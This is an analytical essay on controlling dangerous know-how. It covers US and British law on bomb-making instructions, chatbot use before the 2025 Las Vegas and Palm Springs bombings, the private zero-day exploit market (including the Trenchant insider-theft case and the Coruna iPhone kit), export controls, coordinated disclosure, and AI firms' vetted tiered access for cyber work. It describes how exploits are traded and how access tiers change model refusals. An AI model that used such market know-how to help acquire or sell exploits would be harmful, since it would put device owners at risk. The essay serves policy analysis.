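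GAO also wanted to analyse the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a form that auditors could readily use. Evaluating 16 years of chemical security will therefore be difficult. CISA also has fewer people to do the work, as its active chemical security staff in the two main divisions fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later.

### The Justice Department's report on instructions

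Congress considered bomb-making instructions after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joe Biden added a clause to the 1996 Antiterrorism Act that required the attorney general to study how easily people could get bomb-making information and whether the law could restrict it. The US Department of Justice reported its findings in *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997).

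On the first question, the department found that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily find them. Officials located at least 50 relevant publications in the Library of Congress alone, and many more on the early World Wide Web. The department also linked published instructions to bombings and expected such instructions to keep helping terrorists.

If instructions are easy to find, suppressing one copy achieves almost nothing, although a potential bomber still has to pick a reliable version and understand it.

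On the second question, the report distinguished between three kinds of speech: advocating violence, publishing lawfully obtained information to the world, and passing information to someone as part of a crime. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, leaves the government the most room to punish the third kind. For example, an accomplice who gives a getaway driver directions can be convicted even if he did nothing else.

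Feinstein had proposed a law against distributing bomb-making information. In its *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, the Domestic Policy Council told the White House that the department supported the aim but suggested changes. The department's main worry was that the law could cover a publisher who knows that some unidentified reader will eventually misuse a book, as the author of a chemistry textbook might. It suggested requiring knowledge about a particular recipient.

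### What the 1999 statute punishes

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) says that the bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concern about free speech, and that the department's report helped it pass. The bill became law in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison.

Under the section, a person who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, or distributes information about it, commits a crime only if they intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or know that the particular person receiving it intends to do so.

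A retired mining engineer who gives a public lecture on blasting commits no offence under this section, even if an audience member later builds a bomb. She does commit one if he tells her beforehand that he plans to attack a courthouse and she then teaches him what he wants to know, even if the lesson has the same content as the lecture. The statute is in effect a purpose check that applies only when the teacher already knows the student's purpose, and it doesn't require her to ask.

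Prosecutors have used the section sparingly. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty and received a year in prison in 2003. That year, Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist with an arson conviction, gave a talk in San Diego and explained how he had made his device after someone in the audience asked. The jury at his 2007 trial could not agree whether he had meant the audience to copy him. He later pleaded guilty and received a year and a day. The case against Jarrett Smith, a soldier who had shared instructions online, including with an undercover FBI agent, was easier, and he received 30 months in 2020.

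Coronado's trial shows how hard it is to prove intent when someone speaks to a room full of strangers. Smith had exchanged messages with individuals, so prosecutors had a written record of what he knew about them.

### Brandenburg and the hit-man manual

The Supreme Court set the modern limit on punishing advocacy in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, under a law against promoting violence for political ends, after he hinted at "revengeance" against the government in a speech at a filmed rally. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

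A manual almost never meets that test. Years may pass before anyone acts on it, so any resulting harm is hardly imminent. If *Brandenburg* applied to instructions, their publishers could almost never be held liable.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a federal appeals court decided that *Brandenburg* does not always apply. In 1993 a hired killer murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following many of the directions in *Hit Man*, a book for would-be contract killers. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, and a district judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*. The appeals court revived it in 1997, reasoning that detailed instructions can amount to aiding and abetting rather than abstract advocacy. The judges drew on the Justice Department's report from earlier that year.

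The ruling is narrower than it sounds because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the early legal argument, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. Few other publishers would concede that, and a newspaper or an encyclopedia could truthfully deny it. Paladin's side settled in 1999, before a trial could establish what the company had intended. Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, but copies continued to circulate online.

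Publishers therefore seldom face punishment in the United States, mainly because they write for people they will never meet. Stopping publication in advance is even harder. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but six months later a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case.

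There are good reasons for the American rule besides the constitutional one. Miners, firefighters, bomb-disposal officers and novelists have legitimate uses for information about explosives, and a government that may ban dangerous information will be tempted to ban embarrassing information too. But the rule also means that US law relies heavily on controlling materials.

### Britain's law on possession

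British law can punish people for reading instructions. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned to use the information.

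The main protection is a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes journalism and academic research. As with Britain's new offences for car-theft devices, the prosecution must disprove any excuse supported by some evidence. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, also limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes things like train timetables, even though they might help a terrorist.

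Two cases about the same notorious manual, which American booksellers sell openly, show how much depends on the defendant's excuse for having it. In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, a student who said he had printed part of it for a university role-playing game. In 2021 another jury convicted Ben John, a former student who had collected large amounts of extreme right-wing material. The judge suspended his sentence, but the Court of Appeal sent him to prison for two years.

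This means police and a jury check a person's purpose after they have obtained the file, and the authorities can step in before anyone buys a chemical. An American prosecutor who found the same file on a laptop would need evidence of a plan. But even people with a good excuse may be arrested and held before they can prove it. In 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a postgraduate student at Nottingham who was researching terrorism, over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from a US government website. They held him for nearly a week before releasing him without charge.

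The European Union is moving towards the British approach for one type of information. The Commission has proposed making it a crime to create, possess or share blueprints for 3D-printed guns without authorisation. On 4 December 2026 ministers agreed their position on the law, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and they must now negotiate with the European Parliament. They describe blueprints as an essential prerequisite for 3D-printing guns. This argument for control is stronger for design files than for books, because a printer can follow a file for an owner who has never learned to make a gun.

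### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police announced six days later that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to Fortune (2025), he had asked about explosive materials and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Police slides described in a report in the AI Incident Database also showed that he asked where he could legally buy supplies along his route.

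Kevin McMahill, the Las Vegas sheriff, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer". MPR News (2025) reported him saying it was the first case he knew of on American soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. According to Police1, OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about how worrying the chatbot's role was.

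McMahill and OpenAI could both be right. An answer can contain nothing new and still save a person hours of searching, particularly if it fits his own route and plans. But saving time is much less than a game-changer. Livelsberger was an experienced soldier who could use a search engine, and police haven't identified anything in the answers that he couldn't have found without a chatbot. The slides focused on his questions, so outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's description of the replies.

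Several of the questions would also have been hard to refuse. Many people driving through Arizona with fireworks want to know whether they are breaking the law, and a chatbot that won't tell them doesn't make anyone safer. The questions looked more suspicious together than individually, but investigators saw them together only after the explosion.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and damaged buildings on several blocks. In June federal agents arrested Daniel Park, from Washington state, when he landed in New York on a flight from Poland (The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025)). The two had met in online forums for people who believe that nobody should be born. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested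 on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accused Park of paying for large amounts of an explosive precursor and shipping it to Bartkus.

The criminal complaint also mentioned an AI chatbot, but news reports disagree about who used it. Fox News reported that it was Park, while other outlets said it was Bartkus. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) described a discussion about how to make a blast as powerful as possible. Park died in federal custody later in June, so none of this was tested at trial.

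That question is much more alarming than one about fireworks law, and the operator of a hosted model would have had far better grounds to refuse it. The public accounts don't show what the chatbot replied or whether the reply affected the bomb. The men had other ways to learn. Park had spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home early in 2025. Relatives told investigators that the pair were "running experiments" in the garage, but none of them had reported it.

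Park allegedly bought and sent materials, so a check on chemical sales might have mattered more than a chatbot's refusal. Even this is uncertain, because analysis of the blast site could not prove that the bomb contained the precursor he was accused of supplying. Congress had told DHS in 2007 to register buyers and sellers of that chemical. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not brought one into force when the bomb went off.

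## Exploit brokerage: private vetting of buyers and sellers

A zero-day exploit is working code that uses a software flaw the developer does not know about or has not fixed. The name refers to how many days the developer has had to fix the flaw. Police forces and spy agencies use these exploits to get into phones and computers, and many agencies buy them from private companies. A broker buys exploits from the people who write them and resells them.

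Unlike explosives dealers, who need a federal licence, exploit brokers in the United States can trade without any licence, although export rules can apply once the code leaves the country. Buyers and sellers therefore have to vet each other, even though most people in the business have good reason to hide who they are.

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with about 30 people, including founders of exploit companies and current and former officials. Many spoke anonymously, and DeSombre Bernsen acknowledges that many of the interviewees were colleagues and one was her husband. Her figures are best read as informed estimates from inside the trade.

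### What an exploit is worth

An exploit for a widely used product can take six to 18 months of full-time work. After finding a flaw, the developer has to write code that exploits it reliably on several versions of the product without alerting the target. A modern phone has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits to defeat them. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought that thousands of people worldwide could do this kind of work, but only a few hundred could learn to do it well.

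An exploit can become worthless overnight, because it stops working on every device that installs the maker's fix. Charlie Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described in a 2007 paper how he sold one exploit to an American government agency for $50,000 and lost the sale of another because Microsoft fixed the flaw first. But a 2017 study of more than 200 exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation found that they lasted 6.9 years on average.

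Governments pay for access they can't easily get otherwise, such as to the phone of a foreign official who never clicks on suspicious links. In September 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian broker, publicly offered up to $20 million for a complete set of exploits for an iPhone or Android phone. Such offers are partly advertising, and most deals are much smaller.

### How an exploit reaches a government

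Suppose a researcher in Vietnam has written an exploit and wants to sell it to a Western government. Agencies rarely advertise for sellers. According to DeSombre Bernsen, a seller needs either an existing government contract to sell through or the name of the right official, so companies hire people who have recently left an agency. The researcher has neither and so sells to a middleman, who may sell to another before the exploit reaches someone with a contract.

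A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the going rate might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. The researcher would receive 10 to 13 per cent of the final price. Some of the rest pays for useful work, such as testing the code or combining it with other exploits, but much of it probably pays for the intermediaries' contacts.

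Researchers have no register of brokers to check, the way a pharmacist can check a doctor's registration. They rely instead on personal contacts, which are not a very reliable substitute. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that foreign intelligence officers approach them at conferences and pretend to work for a member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. North Korean hackers have also targeted researchers since 2022 to steal their exploits.

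Each middleman also makes it harder to see where an exploit came from and where it went. The agency often doesn't know who found the flaw, and the researcher doesn't know how many governments now have it. A wholesaler of controlled drugs has to record whom it buys from and whom it sells to. Exploit dealers have some reason to avoid such records, since a list of who found which flaw would be extremely useful to a hostile spy agency.

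DeSombre Bernsen proposes that the US government sponsor its own broker, inside a federally funded research centre, to simplify purchases. This would give researchers an identifiable buyer and could cut out several middlemen. But she aims to help the United States compete with China for exploits, and an agency that buys more of them will probably leave more flaws unfixed.

### Staged payments and exclusivity clauses

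An exploit is awkward to sell because a buyer who has seen the code no longer needs to pay for it, while a seller who is paid in full first could hand over something that doesn't work. Buyers and sellers usually compromise on payment in stages. In 2013 Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, agreed to pay a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, $45,000 in three instalments for an exploit for Adobe's Flash software, according to company emails that a hacker leaked two years later.

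If the maker fixes the flaw before the last instalment, the seller may lose the rest of the money. Until the final payment, the seller therefore has a reason to keep quiet and to avoid selling the exploit too widely, because every extra user makes discovery more likely.

A buyer can also pay for exclusivity, meaning that the seller promises not to sell the exploit to anyone else. As with any information, an audit of the seller's stock can't show whether the seller has kept this promise. Discovering that someone else is using the same flaw doesn't prove a breach either, because another researcher may have found it independently. DeSombre Bernsen reports that the buyer can only take the seller's word for it. She adds that these coincidences are becoming more common because so many researchers study the same few companies' products. AI tools for finding flaws will presumably make them more common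 still.

Estimates of how often this happens vary a lot. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders had discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile after a year. In another 2017 study, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated annual rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. The higher the true rate, the easier it is for a dishonest seller to blame the effects of a resale on independent rediscovery.

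### Promises about the final customer

Many brokers say they sell only to approved governments. This is a kind of purpose check, but the broker decides which governments to approve, and few outsiders can see the customer list. Operation Zero advertised that its end user was always a country outside NATO.

A conscientious broker can still misjudge a buyer. Netragard, an American company, had limited itself to buyers in the United States before it sold exploits to Hacking Team. When the 2015 leak exposed Hacking Team's customers, which included the security services of Sudan, Netragard closed its exploit business and said it could not adequately vet the ethics of new buyers. The decision was to its credit, but it did not affect the code Netragard had already sold.

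### The Peter Williams case

Peter Williams had the background that people in this market treat as proof of trustworthiness. In the 2010s he worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, the hacking-tools division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells only to the US government and its allies, and kept its sensitive code on a network isolated from the internet.

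Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the case using court records. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor, contacted Operation Zero and agreed to sell an exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Over the next three years he stole at least eight tools from Trenchant by copying them from its isolated network to a portable drive.

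The sales followed the normal customs of the trade. The seller signed a separate written contract for each tool as "John Taylor". The buyer made a first payment after confirming that the code worked, and paid more if it kept working. In one contract, from December 2023, the buyer promised $2 million. Another included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Court records don't show whether the Russians knew who their supplier was, but they didn't need to rely on his name because they could test the code.

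Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, possibly because Operation Zero had resold it. Williams then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker was offering part of a Trenchant product. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the employee who ran its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the isolated network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

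Trenchant knew that the code had left a network that only certain staff could access. Its new general manager was one of them, though the company had no reason to think he was the thief. A company in that position should bring in an investigator who doesn't report to anyone on the access list.

The inquiry may also have harmed an innocent colleague. In February 2025 Williams suspended an employee by video call, and Trenchant later fired the man. A co-worker told him the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He denies leaking them. It isn't clear whether Williams was trying to shift the blame, or whether he had sold any Chrome exploits himself.

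The FBI was running its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams signed a contract for another $500,000, although he knew the agency wanted to speak to him about the thefts. In July he told agents that the thief had most likely copied the code from the isolated network to an external device. When they later confronted him with the evidence, he admitted that he had copied it that way himself.

The contracts were worth more than $4 million, and court records confirm that he received at least $1.3 million of that. He converted the cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange that generally didn't ask customers who they were. A bank would have had to verify his identity and consider where the money came from, which is called a know-your-customer check. He spent some of the proceeds on luxury watches and a house in Washington.

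### The sentence and the sanctions

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison; prosecutors had requested nine years. The chief prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, said in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia) that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. Outsiders can't check her claim because the court heard the details of the damage in a closed session.

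The charge concerned stolen property. An independent researcher who sold Operation Zero an equally dangerous exploit of her own would not have committed this offence, though she might have broken export law.

On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed to punish the theft of trade secrets. MeriTalk quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom the Treasury didn't name. One of the five associates was a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that has attacked hospitals.

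Sanctions can't retrieve the tools, and losing access to the American banking system may not hurt a Russian company with Russian customers much. But sanctions give researchers a public list of buyers to avoid, the closest thing this market has to a revoked licence. A broker can get around the list by opening a new company under another name.

### Coruna, from a government customer to thieves

Exploits can end up in hacking toolkits such as Coruna, which targeted iPhones. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the kit contained 23 exploits arranged in five chains and could attack phones running versions of iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. The attack required only that a vulnerable phone load a web page containing the code.

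Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the complete kit on many fake finance sites, mainly to steal cryptocurrency.

Google says it is unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects an active second-hand market. Press reports have suggested that the kit began at Trenchant, which would connect it to Williams, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

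| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A surveillance company's customer used parts of the kit | Google captured the code | Documented |
| Suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians | Google found the same code and exploits | Use documented, identity of the group is Google's assessment |
| Criminals in China used the complete kit | Google recovered it from their websites | Documented |
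| The US government commissioned or owned it | The security firm iVerify's reading of the code | Expert opinion |
| Trenchant built at least part of it | Two anonymous former L3Harris employees | Unconfirmed accounts |
| Williams sold it to Operation Zero | Press speculation | No public proof |

Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) brings together the last three claims. The two former employees who spoke to TechCrunch knew the company's iPhone tools, so their account deserves some weight. Williams was also selling tools during the years when someone must have assembled the kit. But Google's first sighting involved a surveillance company's customer, and a simple sale from Williams to Russia doesn't explain how that customer got the kit, though Google may not have seen the groups in the order they acquired it.

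iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole called Coruna the first case the firm had seen of probable US government tools falling into the hands of both adversaries and criminals. There is an earlier example outside the world of phones. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Windows, and North Korean hackers used it a month later in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

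By the time Google found Coruna, it was hardly a zero-day kit any more. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it exploited in January 2024, over a year before the first sighting. The kit remained useful because many people put off updating their phones. An old exploit may be useless to spies who want one particular official's phone, but a thief can attack thousands of strangers and rob the ones who haven't updated.

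Criminals were still using Coruna in late 2026. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that used more than 480 advertising domains to spread Coruna and similar exploit kits, with targets in over 47 countries. On 16 November, another attacker planted code in scripts on the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC. The code could load an iPhone exploit kit, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026), though investigators had not reported any phones taken over.

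Nobody has a good count of spyware victims. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites iVerify's finding that nearly one in 900 scans of consumers' iPhones and iPads showed signs of spyware. People who scan their devices for spyware are probably more worried about it than average, perhaps with reason, so the rate among all iPhone and iPad users could be much lower.

### IRIS C2, a broker anyone could have founded

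In 2026 the company IRIS C2 advertised payments of $10,000 to $7 million for zero-day exploits. It said on its website that it sold offensive hacking capabilities, and its X account had more than 4,000 followers. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reported in July that Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman were behind the company, and that both had pleaded guilty to felony telecommunications fraud in Ohio over automated calls that spread false claims about postal voting.

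The two had set up fake intelligence companies and used them to spread fabricated allegations about public figures. They had also run an AI lobbying business under assumed names. Wohl told the site that Burkman was not involved in running IRIS C2 day to day, that it had about 40 employees, and that it worked on federal contracts he could not discuss. Its parent company had registered as a federal contractor, but the site found no sign of direct government contracts.

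There is no public evidence that IRIS C2 has bought any exploits. Krebs on Security noted that genuine contractors don't recruit so openly, and experienced researchers who met Wohl may well have walked away. Still, no authority had to approve the business before it began asking strangers for dangerous code. A felony conviction would normally bar someone from selling dynamite, and it can keep a locksmith off the car key-code registry. A young researcher without contacts in the trade might mistake the contractor registration for a credential, but it mostly shows that a company has filled in the forms needed to bid for work.

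### Export controls and researchers' objections

Governments regulate some sales of hacking tools across borders. The main agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Each member writes its own rules, because the arrangement isn't a treaty. Its members include Russia but not China or Israel.

In December 2013 the members added controls on systems used to create, deliver or command "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing such software. They defined it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections in order to extract data or change how the device operates. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, because then anyone who travelled with an infected laptop might need a licence.

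Security researchers objected strongly when the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. The proposal covered "technology for developing" intrusion software, which could include an explanation of how an exploit works. An American who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed an export licence to tell the company about it, and a multinational might have needed one for its own security staff in different countries to discuss it. Licensing takes weeks, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult.

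The department received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. The United States went back to negotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The eventual American rule, which took effect in March 2022, allows many exports without an individual licence but is stricter about sales to certain foreign governments.

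The researchers were right about the first version, which would have restricted people who repair software as well as people who break into it. The later exemption works as a purpose check, since the same description of a flaw may or may not need a licence, depending on why someone is sending it.

Export controls work best on established companies, which have an office and customers to lose. In 2016, Italy revoked Hacking Team's general permission to export its spyware after the leaked emails caused embarrassment. Controls do much less to stop an individual who uses a pseudonym and an encrypted connection. The American export rules also don't cover a sale between two Americans in the same city.

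### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for governments, which more than 20 countries supported. Under the code, governments should use such tools lawfully and with independent oversight, control exports, and favour responsible suppliers when they buy.

It is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has joined. But the approach has some merit, because governments are the main legitimate customers, and a supplier can ignore a code of conduct more easily than the loss of its largest customer. In 2023 President Joe Biden barred US agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened national security or had enabled human rights abuses. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the Trump administration has since moved away from this approach and is more concerned with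 competing against China.

Supporters of the code will also have to decide how closely to examine their suppliers' suppliers. If a government vets the contractor that delivers an exploit but not the three middlemen behind it, its money can still reach a broker it would never deal with directly.

### China's reporting rules

China has taken more control over researchers. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may tell the product's maker, including a foreign one, but they may not give details of an unpublished flaw to other foreign organisations or individuals. They also generally may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available.

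Some of this resembles ordinary good practice, and a ministry that hears about flaws early can warn hospitals and power companies. But the ministry hears about them before a fix is ready, and it shares the reports with other parts of the state. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese government hackers use more zero-day exploits. This is plausible but hard to prove, because those hackers have many other sources.

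In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

According to DeSombre Bernsen, Chinese policy since 2016 has channeled exploits from East Asia's market to China's military and intelligence services. She also cites analysts who think China has deliberately made it easy for foreigners to sell to it. If they are right, the most convenient buyer for the researcher in Vietnam may be China, the buyer Western governments least want supplied.

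### Getting the flaw fixed instead

A researcher who finds a flaw can use coordinated disclosure instead of selling it. She reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days for the fix and another 30 for users to install it. Without a deadline, some companies would leave flaws unfixed for years, much as lock makers did with flaws in master-key systems.

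Disclosing a flaw to the software's maker makes the exploit useless against anyone who installs the update, even if a thief or a foreign spy already has a copy. Every other safeguard in this trade tries to keep the exploit away from the wrong people. With disclosure, the researcher doesn't have to judge whether a buyer is honest, and the maker can publish the fix without knowing who else has found the flaw.

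Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer used to pay far less than selling it to a broker, but the gap has narrowed. In October 2025 Apple raised its top standard reward to $2 million, the same as the largest known contract in the Williams case. That sum is for a complete attack of the kind spyware companies sell, and most reports earn far less. Even so, a researcher who could get $100,000 from a middleman might earn more by going to the manufacturer.

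A government that has bought an exploit can report the flaw to the product's maker. The United States has had a formal process for deciding whether to do so for years, and it published the rules in 2017. Under those rules, a non-disclosure agreement with a private supplier can restrict what the government may reveal. A secrecy clause that protects a broker's price can therefore leave millions of people using products with a flaw that their government knows about.

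A lawsuit filed in July 2026 shows the two approaches in direct conflict. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company that sells phone-unlocking tools to police, accused a former contractor and a rival firm of revealing its trade secrets by publishing a flaw in older iPhone chips. According to the Ukrainian news report *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026), Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple and might let it fix the flaw, which made the flaw less valuable to Magnet's customers. Phone owners would presumably welcome a fix.

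But the benefit depends on whether Apple can repair the flaw. If the flaw is built into the chip and no update can remove it, publication may help thieves while leaving owners no protection except buying a new phone. The locksmiths' old complaint about Matt Blaze would then be fair, although owners might still want to know which phones to replace. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reported that a judge had ordered the usbliter8 exploit taken down. A takedown order doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

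A security fix protects only the people who install it. Security researchers described DarkSword, another iPhone toolkit, in March 2026, and according to Pogorelec a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Apple had fixed the six flaws DarkSword used, but criminals could now adapt the code to attack anyone who had not updated. In December, The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) reported that WhatsApp would require people with vulnerable versions of iOS to update. This will annoy some users, and a few may have phones too old for the new software, but it should get the fix to many people who ignored earlier reminders.

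## AI developers' access programmes for vetted users

AI models can now find flaws in software and write working exploits for them, work that exploit brokers pay skilled researchers to do. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the most dangerous part of this ability to vetted customers. They use tiered access, in which users who pass stricter checks get a model that refuses less or can do more. OpenAI has a similar programme for biology.

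These programmes are new, and the rules change every few months. OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026, and Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to a restricted model in April. Nobody appears to have measured whether the vetting has prevented any attacks.

### Matching content to credentials

Wybitul proposes addressing the dual-use dilemma by sorting a model's possible outputs into categories and matching each category to the credentials that would justify an answer. Anyone could ask how vaccines work, but a user with a detailed question about a dangerous virus might have to prove that they work in a suitable laboratory. A virologist wouldn't have to show through her prompts that she means well, and the developer could set stricter limits for unvetted users than for vetted ones.

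Wybitul estimated that 0.85 per cent of queries would trigger a check. Most people would hardly notice, and someone planning meals might never face one. The burden would fall mainly on specialists such as security testers, who might face several checks in a morning, though specialists are also the people most likely to have a credential.

The existing programmes are cruder than this. They approve a user once for a whole field, then leave individual requests to the model and to classifiers (automated filters for forbidden content). Anthropic at least keeps the fields separate. Approval for security work does not change its biology safeguards, according to its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

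### How OpenAI checks an individual

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request. The company started with a pilot and in August introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as The Stack reported.

A freelance researcher who wants ChatGPT's help in analysing malware can apply for Blue if she is at least 18 and has a paid plan. OpenAI first requires her to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and text-message codes, and to register a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the one signing in. Only then can she verify her identity, and passing that check doesn't guarantee approval.

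Much of this sensibly protects her account from thieves. A stolen approved account would be dangerous, just as locksmiths' programming tools are when someone steals them from a van. But if she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may never get back into her account.

An identity check reveals little about what an applicant will do, so OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion concerns usefulness more than danger. A careful hobbyist may be no riskier than a large security company, but would find it harder to demonstrate this ability.

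### How OpenAI checks an organisation

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company seeking access first describes its security capabilities and planned work. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then contacts the company to complete a "know your business" check, the corporate version of a bank's know-your-customer check. OpenAI makes its own assessment afterwards.

Companies approved for Red must also use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins in one place. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model, requests sent by a company's own software must normally come from approved network addresses. This restriction would make a stolen password much less useful to a thief working from somewhere else.

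Some of the security rules rely on organisations' own assurances. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) let an organisation attest that its sign-on system resisted phishing instead of enrolling each employee in Advanced Account Security. The onboarding guide describes no inspections like those ATF carries out at explosives stores.

After approval, the models behave differently only once an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, an employee signed in through ChatGPT also has to switch it on before making a request. These steps should limit the looser safeguards to staff who have a use for them.

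Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Otherwise a single approved company could give access to thousands of people OpenAI had never checked, much faster than drugs could be diverted from a pharmacy.

### The same request at different tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of how its models responded to similar requests. A user asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw, to confirm that a repair worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect affected software. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration.

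The user then asked the models to test the attack on a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined this too and suggested checks that didn't involve breaking in. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then offering to a small group of defenders, ran the test.

Nothing in the published request showed that the user had permission to attack that system. OpenAI had checked the customer in advance and was relying on them to follow the rules. A NASTF locksmith also works largely on trust but must document every job.

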